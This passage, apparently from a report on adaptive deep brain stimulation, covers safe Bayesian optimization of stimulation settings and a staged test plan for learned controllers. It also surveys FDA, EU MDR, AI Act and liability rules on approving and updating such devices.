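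An early algorithm, SafeOpt, guaranteed only that performance would not fall below a critical value. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, extended it to several separate safety limits, which suits deep brain stimulation because a setting that stops tremor can also slur speech. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* describes an algorithm that first expands the region known to be safe and then looks for the best setting inside it. The algorithm can also use preferences, so a patient could say which of two settings felt better without scoring either.

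These guarantees hold only with high probability, and only if the search starts from a safe setting and side effects change smoothly with the settings. They also require side effects to appear before the next trial.

Researchers have tried related methods in patients. In *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (2022), Sarikhani, Ferleger and Mitchell measured tremor with a smartwatch and let an algorithm change the DBS settings within safety constraints in people with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor, a disorder that causes shaking. Tremor suits this approach because a watch can measure it quickly. *SAFE-OPT* (2024) also adds safety constraints to the search for DBS settings, which otherwise takes clinicians months of trial and error.

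Psychiatric uses are harder because the measurements are noisy. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, simulated searches of up to 1,200 trials. Standard methods did not consistently find the best setting when its effect size (the improvement divided by the standard deviation of the measurements) was below 0.3. An earlier DBS study of reaction time had found an effect size of only 0.185. At that size, it takes about 460 trials of each setting to tell two of them apart reliably.

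The standard methods failed mainly because they kept testing settings at the edges of the permitted range, where the model's predictions were least certain. In a patient, the upper edge is also where side effects are most likely. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge changed the model so that it avoided the edges, and the search then worked for effects as small as 0.1. But they gave the algorithm the true safety boundary in advance, so the study tested how well it searches inside a known boundary and did not test how safely it can find one.

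The rat experiment described earlier shows how this research can move from simulation to living animals. Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues (2023) first developed the approach on a computer in *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods*. In the later *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, the algorithm chose amplitudes for the six rats that were similar to those the researchers found by testing the whole range. The same comparison is worth making in people wherever the full range is safe to test.

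Most such searches assume that the best setting stays the same. *Dawn till dusk* describes a version that follows slow changes in the best setting, including daily rhythms, but it has been tested in a computational model of DBS.

### From shadow operation to home use

Even a controller that has passed all these tests should take over gradually. In shadow operation, it receives the patient's live signal and records what it would do, while the existing controller keeps running the stimulator. This exposes it to real meals, sleep, exercise and artifacts at almost no risk. But the brain responds to the stimulation it actually receives, so if the new controller would have raised the amplitude at 10:00, the shadow log can't show what beta power would have been at 10:05.

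A learned controller can be tested in closed loop during supervised clinic sessions. The Duke team ran a session of continuous DBS between any two sessions with learned networks. In the follow-up study, a controller went on to longer testing only if clinicians judged that it gave at least moderate benefit.

Short sessions can reveal immediate problems but can miss rare ones. Even if a fault never appeared in the roughly 15 hours that Duke's networks spent in control, it could still occur as often as once every five hours, at 95% confidence. Finding rare faults therefore requires home use, and narrow limits on the controller reduce the harm during that time. The limits also hide some problems, so each wider setting needs a new period of observation.

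### A worked test plan

Suppose a manufacturer wants to give the patient from the first worked example a learned controller. Her dual-threshold device keeps stimulation between 2.2 and 2.7 mA, raising it by at most 0.2 mA per minute and lowering it by at most 0.1 mA per minute. The new controller is a small locked network that takes the last 20 minutes of beta power as input and outputs a target amplitude every ten seconds. A supervisor enforces the existing amplitude limits and ramp rates. The figures in the test plan are illustrative, not an accepted standard.

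| Stage | Test | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Verify the network for all beta readings from 0 to 2,000, and verify the supervisor separately | The delivered amplitude can never break the limits or ramps |
| Simulation | Run the real implant hardware on 200 simulated patients that played no part in training, with medication cycles, heartbeats, walking and a shifting electrode | In every type of situation, the network spends no more time at the wrong limit than the dual-threshold rule does |
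| Offline evaluation | Use four weeks of home recordings, plus clinic sessions with small random changes in amplitude | At least 95% of the network's choices resemble choices in the data, and its predicted patient score is no worse than the rule's |
| Shadow operation | Let the network make recommendations for two weeks at home while the rule stays in charge | A clinician can explain every disagreement of more than 0.2 mA that lasts ten minutes |
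| Clinic | Hold four two-hour sessions, on and off medication, with walking, speech and arm-raising tests | No session has to stop early, and no symptom is clearly worse than under the rule |
| Home, narrow limits | Allow only 2.4 to 2.6 mA for two weeks | No serious problem occurs, and the fallback mode works when tested |
| Home, full limits | Alternate the network and the rule in random two-week blocks for three months, without telling the patient which is running | The network improves an outcome the patient cares about without making another one worse |

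The offline stage needs the random changes because the dual-threshold rule always responds the same way to the same history, so its recordings never show what a different amplitude would have done. Random changes of 0.1 mA, always within her limits, would provide some of that information. The last stage compares the network with the rule it would replace. If the two perform equally well, there is little reason to accept the network, which is more complicated.

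Suppose the network has a hidden flaw and mistakes dyskinesia for high beta power. It would still pass the proof stage, because the amplitude never exceeds 2.7 mA. Simulation would reveal the flaw only if the simulated patients had dyskinesia that contaminated the signal. The network might even score well in offline evaluation, because the recordings contain the same false beta power.

Shadow operation offers a better chance of catching the mistake. The clinician might notice that the network's output is 2.7 mA every day about an hour after the patient takes her tablet, when she should need less. But if the dual-threshold rule makes the same mistake, the two outputs will agree and the clinician will see no discrepancy. The clinic sessions held while she is on medication would then be the first good opportunity to see the movements, the rising signal and the rising amplitude together, with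 someone in the room who can stop the stimulation.

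## What must a maker show before such a device is sold?

In the United States, a maker must convince the FDA that there is reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective for its intended use. In the European Union, it must convince a notified body, an independent organization that governments authorize to assess products. Neither system requires proof that automatic control works better than fixed stimulation, and neither has detailed rules for a learned controller in an implant. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices leaves machine learning mostly to private discussions with each maker. The main duties in the EU's AI Act will not apply to implants before August 2028, and a pending reform could remove most of those duties.

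### Premarket approval in the United States

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Implanted stimulators for Parkinson's disease, epilepsy and chronic pain are generally in Class III, the highest, and need premarket approval (PMA). For this approval, the agency reviews the device's own design, manufacturing, laboratory tests and clinical data. The maker of a lower-risk device often has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

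Under the FDA's regulations, a device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed. It is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. The regulations accept evidence from controlled trials, partly controlled studies and well-documented case histories. This helps explain how ADAPT-PD could support an approval even though its comparison with continuous DBS was neither randomized nor blinded.

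To test an unapproved implant on people, a sponsor needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA and the approval of an ethics board. The application describes earlier tests, the trial plan, the risks and the monitoring, and the FDA has 30 days to object. The UCSF and Duke teams needed this exemption for their research-only implant. An exemption only allows a study, and it can require much less evidence than approval for sale. The hours the Duke network spent controlling stimulation in four patients are therefore little guide to what the maker of a commercial version would have to prove.

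### What the adaptive DBS approval rested on

Medtronic added adaptive control to a treatment the FDA had already approved. According to Beudamed's *P960009 S509*, the Percept implants with BrainSense belong to the approval file for Medtronic's older Activa system. The file's number dates from 1996. By July 2025 the file had reached supplement 509, which concerned a new supplier for slitting the aluminum foil in a battery.

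The FDA already had decades of evidence on the surgery, the electrodes and the stimulation, so in 2025 it only had to judge whether the implant could safely change the amplitude on its own. The clinical evidence it cited came from ADAPT-PD, and it approved the feature without concluding that adaptive DBS was better than continuous DBS. The decision is easier to defend because a clinician can switch a patient back to continuous DBS without surgery. A device that offered only adaptive control would have needed a stronger case.

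DBS for dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions, falls under a different rule, the humanitarian device exemption. This exemption is available for conditions affecting no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. The maker must show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk but doesn't have to prove effectiveness. In December 2025, the FDA approved an update to the clinician's programming software under this exemption. The record for that update lists Percept and BrainSense, but the February 2025 approval of adaptive control was for Parkinson's disease.

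### The 2023 guidance on closed-loop control

The FDA's most relevant guidance, from September 2023, is on physiologic closed-loop control. It applies to devices that measure something in the patient and adjust treatment in response, such as ventilators, insulin pumps and automated anesthesia systems. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can use another method that satisfies the law.

The FDA asks makers to analyse hazards from three sources. The first is the patient, whose response to treatment differs from other people's and changes with disease, other drugs and the time of day. The second is the device, whose hazards include noise from movement, inaccurate sensors, delays, lost communication and cyberattacks. The third is the user. A clinician or patient who rarely has to intervene may trust the automation too much, lose track of what it is doing or forget how to take over.

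Makers also have to consider how well the measured signal represents what they want to control. The FDA's example is a device that automatically adjusts a newborn's oxygen. It needs to control the oxygen in the arteries but can continuously measure only an estimate from a clip on the skin. The maker should establish how accurate that estimate is across the intended patients. For adaptive DBS, this advice would require a maker to measure how closely beta power follows symptoms in each kind of patient, including those with tremor.

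The table sets out the main safeguards in the guidance. The last column applies them to the patient from the first worked example.

| Safeguard | What the FDA recommends | For this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on output | Restrict the lowest and highest dose and, where relevant, the total over time | Never below 2.2 or above 2.7 mA |
| Limits on rate of change | Prevent the dose from changing too fast or swinging back and forth | At most 0.2 mA per minute up and 0.1 down |
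| Entry and exit criteria | Start automatic control only with enough information about the patient, and explain why it ends | A clear brain signal before adaptive mode starts |
| Fallback mode | Detect unsafe conditions, move to a safe state and let a person take over | Continuous DBS at an amplitude she has already tolerated |
| Logging | Record variables, mode switches, clinicians' interventions and anything else needed to find the cause of a failure | Beta power, amplitude and every change of threshold |
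| Alarms and warnings | Tell the user about faults, and about a dose that stays at its maximum for longer than expected | A message if stimulation stays at 2.7 mA all afternoon |

The last row describes almost exactly the problem of stuck thresholds in Berlin. The FDA's advice on sensors fits the artifact problem just as well, since the agency asks makers to consider whether the device can recognize a poor signal and how the controller should respond to one. Artifacts still get past the safeguards in current devices, so identifying the right hazard has evidently not been enough to solve it.

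### Worst-case tests and the international standard

The FDA recommends testing the finished device under foreseeable worst-case conditions and across all combinations of its adjustable settings. A test at the default settings can be misleading. Suppose a walking artifact pushes measured beta power above the upper threshold for 30 seconds while stimulation is at 2.2 mA. The amplitude rises by 0.1 mA with the default 2.5-minute ramp, 0.25 mA with the fastest ramp (1 minute), and 0.025 mA with the slowest (10 minutes). The maker has to show that the fastest ramp is acceptable too, at least within the limits that clinicians are likely to choose.

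Makers should also check whether a rule still works at the speed at which the device applies it. The FDA describes a study in which staff adjusted an infusion once an hour using a fixed table. A controller that applied the same table every few minutes might behave differently, so the study's results might not apply to it. Adaptive DBS raises a similar question. In ADAPT-PD, clinicians based the dual thresholds on 30-second averages of beta power, but the controller compared those thresholds with 1.2-second averages, which vary more.

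For much of the engineering detail, the FDA refers makers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing these controllers. The standard covers fallback modes, logging, alarms, ease of use and the analysis of disturbances. It also gives makers common measures of how a controller responds:

- response time, or how quickly the controller reacts to a change;
- settling time, or how long the controlled variable takes to become steady again;
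- overshoot, or how far the variable goes past its target;
- steady-state deviation, or the error that remains once things are steady;
- tracking error, or how far the variable strays from a target that moves.

These measures suit a machine that holds blood pressure at 80. They are harder to apply to the dual-threshold rule, which has no single target and allows any beta power between 250 and 500. A controller could also score well on all five measures while responding to the wrong signal.

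Another difficulty is that the IEC 60601 family excludes the implanted parts of active implants, which fall under a separate series, ISO 14708. A stimulator company can still follow the method in IEC 60601-1-10, but it has to decide how to apply each requirement to a sealed device with a small battery and no screen.

### Two gaps in the guidance

The FDA acknowledges that neurostimulators and pacemakers may need "additional considerations outside the scope of this guidance", and gives long-term use as an example. That is a large exception for a device that may control a patient's brain stimulation for ten years. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the agency added loss of sensor calibration over time to the final version at GE's request, and sensor failure at the request of Medtronic's respiratory business. But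 the link between beta power and symptoms can weaken even if the sensor stays calibrated.

For machine learning, the FDA asks makers to describe the model, how they trained it, and how they collected the data and divided it between training and testing. Makers should also show that the patients in the data resemble the intended users. The FDA's guidance gives no other specific recommendations on machine learning and advises makers to discuss the design and test plan with the agency in advance. So it does not cover several questions that learned controllers raise, such as how much a controller may explore on a patient or what should happen when a signal is unlike anything in the training data.

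This flexibility is defensible because very few learned controllers have run in people, and a detailed rule written now might require the wrong tests. But advance discussions with the FDA are generally confidential, so other makers, doctors and patients can't see what the agency asked for before a device is approved, and may not be able to afterward.

The final guidance also explicitly makes no specific recommendations on clinical testing. The FDA explains that the devices and their risks vary too much for it to make any. Lenz (2022) noted in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* that clinical testing was not a major focus of the draft either. For adaptive DBS, however, the most important weaknesses were in the trial's design.

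Later guidance has partly filled the machine learning gap. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, covering the whole life of a product. It recommends that makers explain how the model works and where its data came from, test it on independent data, report results for different groups of patients and plan to monitor its performance after sale. A stimulator maker could use all of this, but the guidance covers AI in devices of every kind, and much of it is better suited to software that interprets data than to a controller whose output changes the next reading.

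The FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces covers devices for people with paralysis or amputations, so it doesn't address machine learning controllers in deep brain stimulators. A maker of such a controller therefore has to combine several documents, none written for its product, and settle the remaining questions with reviewers.

### European device rules

The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It puts all active implants in Class III, its highest class. A separate rule also puts therapeutic devices in Class III if their built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment, and gives closed-loop systems as an example.

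In the EU, the maker chooses a notified body, which audits the maker's quality system and examines the technical file and clinical evaluation. For many new Class III implants, an EU expert panel may also review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. The notified body doesn't have to follow the panel's opinion, but it must give reasons if it doesn't. If the device passes, the maker can apply the CE mark. No European agency makes the decision as the FDA does.

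The MDR normally requires a clinical investigation for an implant. A maker may be able to avoid a new one if it has modified its own existing device, can show that the two are equivalent and has enough clinical data. The MDR also exempts a list of well-established device types, which the European Commission lengthened in 2026. Makers of the listed devices must still carry out a clinical evaluation based on sufficient data, according to NSF's *European Commission Expands MDR Exemptions for Well-Established Implantable and Class III Devices* (2026). A learned brain stimulation controller would be hard to describe as well established.

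The MDR requires software to perform repeatably and reliably, and it requires measures to reduce the risk from a single fault. A locked network can meet the first requirement as easily as a threshold rule can. A continuously learning algorithm would be harder to assess because its behavior could change after the notified body had examined it.

### When the AI Act will apply

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" AI. AI covered by the MDR usually counts as high-risk if it is a safety component or is itself a product, and the product needs assessment by an outside body. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, clear instructions, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

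The Act's oversight duty requires the maker to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, avoid trusting it too readily, disregard its output and stop it. Makers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, which is a danger for any controller that learns from the effects of its own stimulation.

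Hand-tuned threshold rules probably fall outside the Act, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Duke network would almost certainly count as AI. The UCSF controller is harder to classify, since machine learning helped choose the signal and threshold but the implant ran a simple comparison.

The European Union's high-risk duties for AI inside regulated products were due to apply from August 2, 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's summary of the text, the duties will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products and from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new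 rules*.

Medical devices remain subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. MedTech Europe, a trade association, complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption and medical technology had not. It wanted makers to meet the requirements through the MDR alone. The Commission may instead limit particular AI Act duties where another law already gives equivalent protection. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* confirms that this power extends to medical devices.

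The amendments also narrowed "safety component" to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that only provides automation, convenience or better performance is excluded. A maker might argue that a network choosing stimulation amplitudes only improves performance. Regulators could answer that a wrong amplitude can injure someone, or that the controller's software is itself part of a medical device and needs no safety function to be covered. If the maker's argument succeeded, the component with the clearest safety function would be the supervisor that enforces the stimulation limits, but the supervisor is normally too simple to count as AI.

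A second reform, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would simplify the MDR and move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the list that connects the MDR to the AI Act. Products in Section A must meet the high-risk duties directly, while those in Section B must meet them only as far as lawmakers write them into the rules for that product.

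Parliament's health committee voted on its position on December 3, 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. That day the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a financial interest in such checks, but its concern about AI duties is fair until the MDR includes equivalent requirements. In early December 2026 the reform was still a proposal, and August 2028 remained the legal date.

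The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices, so a stimulator can reach British patients based mainly on a European assessment. In China, by contrast, the national regulator reviews Class III implants itself, and a CE mark or FDA approval does not replace its decision. It published guidelines on AI medical devices in 2022.

### How approval affects lawsuits

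In the United States, a PMA also protects the maker from many lawsuits. Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law, claiming that the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture were faulty.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against the plaintiffs. Federal law bars states from setting safety requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Court held that premarket approval (PMA) imposes federal requirements on the specific device, and that a successful state lawsuit would impose a different requirement. It noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a PMA application, compared with about 20 hours for the lighter review based on equivalence.

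The majority reasoned that a jury sees only the patient a design has injured, while the FDA also weighs the benefit to other patients. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the FDA having good evidence of the harms, and a trial the size of ADAPT-PD can miss rare ones.

Suppose walking produces false beta power, a woman's stimulator raises the amplitude in response, and she falls. If she claims that Medtronic should have added an artifact detector, *Riegel* would probably bar the claim, because the FDA approved the design without one. She would have a better chance if her device ramped twice as fast as the approved specification allowed. State law can provide damages for violating a federal requirement, although courts disagree about which of these claims survive. She could also sue her neurologist for carelessly setting the upper limit, since *Riegel* doesn't protect doctors.

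European law gives makers much less protection. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove negligence, and a CE mark doesn't block the claim. Damage can include medically recognized psychological harm, which matters for a device that might affect mood.

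The directive also addresses the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a complicated device. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, such as the stimulator's logs, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. When judging whether a product was defective, the court has to consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

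Makers can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. A patient whose neurologist chose the wrong thresholds might have no defective product to sue over. People who already have implants generally remain under the EU's 1985 directive, which also imposes liability without negligence but does less to help them prove their case. Under that directive, the EU's highest court held in 2015 that a pacemaker could count as defective because others of the same model had a potential fault, without proof that the patient's own device had the fault.

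## When may the algorithm change after approval?

In the United States, a clinician can adjust a stimulator within its approved ranges without new permission, and the device can adjust its own output under its approved rule. The maker generally needs the FDA's approval before installing a new version of the algorithm that affects safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the maker ask the agency to approve specific changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). An algorithm that rewrites its own rule would probably need such a plan, but there is no clear public example of a neurostimulator with one.

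### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Who makes the change | New permission in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settings | A neurologist raises the thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500 | Clinician | None, within the approved ranges |
| The output | The amplitude rises from 2.2 to 2.5 mA after beta power crosses a threshold | Device | None |
| The version | New software filters the brain signal differently | Maker | Usually required if the change affects safety or effectiveness |
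| The rule, while in use | A network adjusts its own weights overnight | Device | The maker needs approval beforehand for how the network learns and how far it can change |

The approved ranges can be wide. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), clinicians can set each stimulation limit in Medtronic's adaptive mode anywhere from 0 to 25.5 mA, although the limits in ADAPT-PD were on average less than 1 mA apart. A badly chosen limit could therefore affect a patient more than many software updates would, but regulators leave that choice to the clinician.

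A maker can also need permission to switch on software already in the patient's body. Medtronic built the adaptive feature into its Percept implants but left it disabled in the United States until the 2025 approval. Version 5.0 of the clinician's programming software then made it available, and Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson’s aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals* reports that clinicians could switch it on wirelessly. Existing patients did not need an operation to get the feature, but a faulty feature could reach thousands of people in the same way.

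### The ordinary route

A maker that wants to change an approved device usually files a supplement to its premarket approval. The table shows the main routes in FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*.

| Route | Typical change | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | A significant change in design or performance, or a new use | The FDA carries out a full review of substantial clinical data and may consult outside advisers |
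| 180-day supplement | A significant change to software, components or materials | The maker usually supplies new laboratory tests and relies on the original clinical data |
| Real-time supplement | A minor change to software, design or labeling | The maker and the FDA review it together, and the agency aims to decide within 90 days |
| Special supplement | Certain labeling or manufacturing changes that improve safety | The maker can act before approval, once the FDA confirms that the change qualifies |
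| 30-day notice | A change in manufacturing methods | The maker can proceed after 30 days unless the FDA objects |
| Annual report | A change that doesn't affect safety or effectiveness | The maker reports it afterward |

A change so large that it creates a new generation of the device may need an entirely new application.

The special supplement has limited use for fixing software faults. If Medtronic found that a common exercise produced false beta power, it could quickly add a warning to the instructions. But the list of qualifying changes doesn't include redesigning the algorithm, so the company would normally have to wait for approval before installing a better filter.

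### What real supplements look like

FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* lists 97 supplements for the RNS epilepsy device since its approval in 2013. The table compares five of them with the adaptive DBS supplement, whose dates come from *Stimulator, Electrical, Implanted, For Parkinsonian Symptoms*.

| Change | Route | Received | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update to the RNS programming tablet and data system | Real-time | May 11, 2020 | August 4, 2020 | 85 |
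| Remote management of the RNS tablet and changes to its login | Real-time | February 23, 2021 | May 24, 2021 | 90 |
| Improvements to the RNS tablet's programming software | Real-time | April 29, 2022 | July 28, 2022 | 90 |
| Revised questionnaire on the qualifications of RNS implanting and programming centres | 180-day | October 17, 2022 | February 10, 2023 | 116 |
| Tablet or laptop as the RNS patient's home monitor | Real-time | May 31, 2023 | August 28, 2023 | 89 |
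| Adaptive DBS for Percept | Panel-track | April 17, 2024 | February 20, 2025 | 309 |

Most of these RNS changes involved equipment outside the body. Even a change to how a clinician's tablet receives updates can need FDA approval. In 2023 Medtronic filed a supplement to deliver firmware to its tablets wirelessly, and FDA took 90 days to approve it for the dystonia version of Medtronic's system.

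The FDA does not approve every supplement as filed. In December 2025, NeuroPace filed one to extend RNS to generalized epilepsy (NeuroPace, 2025), but the company later announced that the FDA had found the supplement not approvable in its current form.

NeuroPace has also added machine learning to the RNS system through this process. In May 2026, the company announced approval of ECoG Assistant, which picks out brain recordings for physicians to review but doesn't control stimulation (NeuroPace, 2026). The company developed the tool using 124,450 recordings that epilepsy specialists had labelled.

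### Approving changes in advance

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a manufacturer doesn't need a supplement for a change that is consistent with an approved predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The device must already be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get an inadequate controller approved by promising to improve it later.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the same three parts:

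1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, install the new version and inform users. If a change fails for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker must record the failure and not install the change.
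3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. It also covers effects on the rest of the device, such as the hardware.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. If a detector finds 90% of artifacts and each update is allowed to perform up to 2 percentage points worse than the one before, detection could fall to 80% after five updates without any of them failing a test. A comparison with the original would show the total decline.

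A plan must also state whether each change is global or local, and whether it is manual or automatic. A global change gives every device the same new version, while a local one adapts the device to a particular hospital or patient. The maker must explain which conditions justify a local change. A manual update involves a person, who may review or approve it, for example, while software carries out an automatic update by itself.

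The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but notes that they add complexity, and it suggests that makers limit how far these changes can go. It strongly encourages makers of implants and other high-risk devices to discuss a plan with the agency early.

Makers should tell users in the labeling that the device has an authorized plan for updates, which may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labeling should describe what changed, the supporting data and the device's current performance. The FDA also recommends a public summary of the planned changes and tests, although makers can withhold trade secrets. A neurologist could then check whether a patient's new symptoms began after an update, if the clinic knows which version the patient has.

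A plan can't change the device's intended use, and the FDA thinks most new indications are too hard to assess in advance. The maker also has to follow the protocol exactly. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The company needs a new application even though the plan covered the retraining. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, warns that unauthorized departures from a plan can lead to enforcement action such as seizure of the product.

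### Does any neurostimulator have a plan?

FDA's entry for the original 2013 approval of RNS lists "No" under "Predetermined Change Control Plan Authorized". Congress did not create these plans until 2022, and a later supplement could have added one. NeuroPace did not mention a plan when it announced ECoG Assistant, and Medtronic's adaptive feature went through an ordinary panel-track supplement.

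Today's threshold rules are written by hand, so the AI guidance doesn't cover them. But the law isn't limited to AI, and King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* notes that the agency published draft guidance for other devices in August 2024. Medtronic could therefore propose a change control plan for its existing rules without adding machine learning.

The following three cases are hypothetical, and the FDA could reach a different view of a real device.

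### Case 1: retraining an artifact detector

Suppose an approved stimulator includes a small locked network that recognizes movement artifacts. When the network detects one, the device holds the stimulation amplitude steady instead of following the signal. The maker wants to retrain the network on more recordings of people walking and send the new version to every patient.

This change is a good candidate for a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), because the maker would use the same kind of signal for the same purpose and could test the result on recordings from new patients. If the plan wasn't part of the original approval, the maker would need a supplement to add it.

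The pass marks need care. Suppose a patient is awake for 16 hours, and artifacts contaminate the signal for two of them.

| | Artifacts caught | Clean signal wrongly rejected | Artifact missed per day | Clean signal lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 70% | 3% | 36 minutes | 25 minutes |
| New detector | 90% | 10% | 12 minutes | 84 minutes |

The new detector catches more artifacts, but it also stops the controller from responding to good signals for almost an extra hour each day. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error does more harm. The protocol should set a limit for each kind of error, and the impact assessment should consider what happens to a patient whose stimulation amplitude stays fixed while her medication wears off.

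Repeated testing can also let through an update that is no improvement. If a version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten such versions will pass is about 40%, assuming the results are independent. FDA asks makers how they will prevent this kind of bias when they reuse test data. A maker could reserve a fresh set of patients for testing the final version.

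Adding a motion sensor might also fit the plan, but only if the maker had specified that input in advance. Using the detector to predict falls would be a new function that needs a new application.

### Case 2: letting software choose the thresholds

Software could recalculate each patient's thresholds every week, using the same percentiles of daytime beta power as the Berlin team.

If the software only suggests thresholds for a clinician to approve, the maker still needs permission to introduce it, probably through a 180-day or panel-track supplement. After that, each accepted suggestion is an ordinary change of settings. If the software instead applies a fixed formula automatically, the initial review would have to be more demanding because no clinician would check each result. Later adjustments to the patient's thresholds wouldn't need separate approval because the formula would stay the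 same.

A learned model that retrains itself for each patient changes automatically and locally, so the maker would probably need a plan that sets out when the model may update and by how much. For the woman with thresholds of 250 and 500, a plan might allow each threshold to move by at most 10% a week, with ceilings of 400 and 700. After four weeks of maximum increases, her lower threshold would be 366, and her upper one would be 700 instead of 732 because of the ceiling.

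These boundaries slow mistakes but don't prevent them. If she spent several weeks exercising more, movement artifacts could raise the recorded beta power, and the model could raise her thresholds in response. Stimulation would then be less likely to increase when she needed it. The plan would need a check on her symptoms as well as the signal.

The FDA's ventilator example is closest to this case because it allows retraining for particular sites and a particular group of patients. But a healthcare provider enters the recommended settings into the ventilator, so the example offers limited support for letting software adjust a brain stimulator without supervision.

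### Case 3: a controller that learns at home

Now suppose the maker wants to replace the threshold rule with a network that updates itself every night. The maker would need at least a panel-track supplement with clinical data, and perhaps a new PMA, and could include a plan for later learning in the same application. A PCCP for the existing device would be the wrong route, because the new controller works on a different principle and the maker can't specify in advance the rules it will learn.

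That plan would be hard to write. The FDA expects makers to test a model on data not used in training, generally from different sites. A company could test the learning method this way on many patients, but the rule the network learns for one woman exists only in her device. The best available check might be to hold back some of her recent recordings and test each update on them, though recordings can't show how her brain would respond to a different amplitude.

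More frequent updates also increase the risk. If one update in 1,000 is harmful but passes the check, a controller that updates every night has about a 31% chance of installing at least one harmful update in a year. With weekly updates, the chance is about 5%. Stimulation limits would reduce the harm, and the plan could require a clinician to approve any large change in the network's behavior. This partly manual plan would be easier to justify but less convenient to use.

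### Significant and predetermined changes in Europe

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker of an approved Class III device must get approval from its notified body before making changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The notified body decides whether the changes require a new assessment or can be covered by a supplement to the certificate.

Some older devices remain on sale in the EU under certificates issued before the current regulation, but only if the maker doesn't significantly change their design or purpose. Under EU guidance, significant changes include changing an algorithm and replacing a user's input with a closed-loop algorithm. The second example describes the step from continuous to adaptive DBS almost exactly.

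The AI Act comes closer to the American plan. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change the maker didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes the maker defined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Even once these duties apply to implants, they won't by themselves remove the need for approval under the device rules. The European Commission's pending reform would add advance change plans to the device rules.

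### Faster fixes or better evidence?

The main argument for PCCPs is that review can leave patients with a fault the maker already knows how to fix. If an artifact problem affected 500 people, a 90-day review would add about 123 patient-years of exposure. A PCCP could shorten that wait without removing the tests, because the FDA would have agreed to them in advance.

The history of adaptive DBS only partly supports this argument. The FDA approved the first Percept implant in June 2020 and the adaptive feature 56 months later, but its review of the feature took only about ten of those months. Much of the delay came from running the trial, and a PCCP would not remove the need for clinical evidence about a new way of controlling stimulation.

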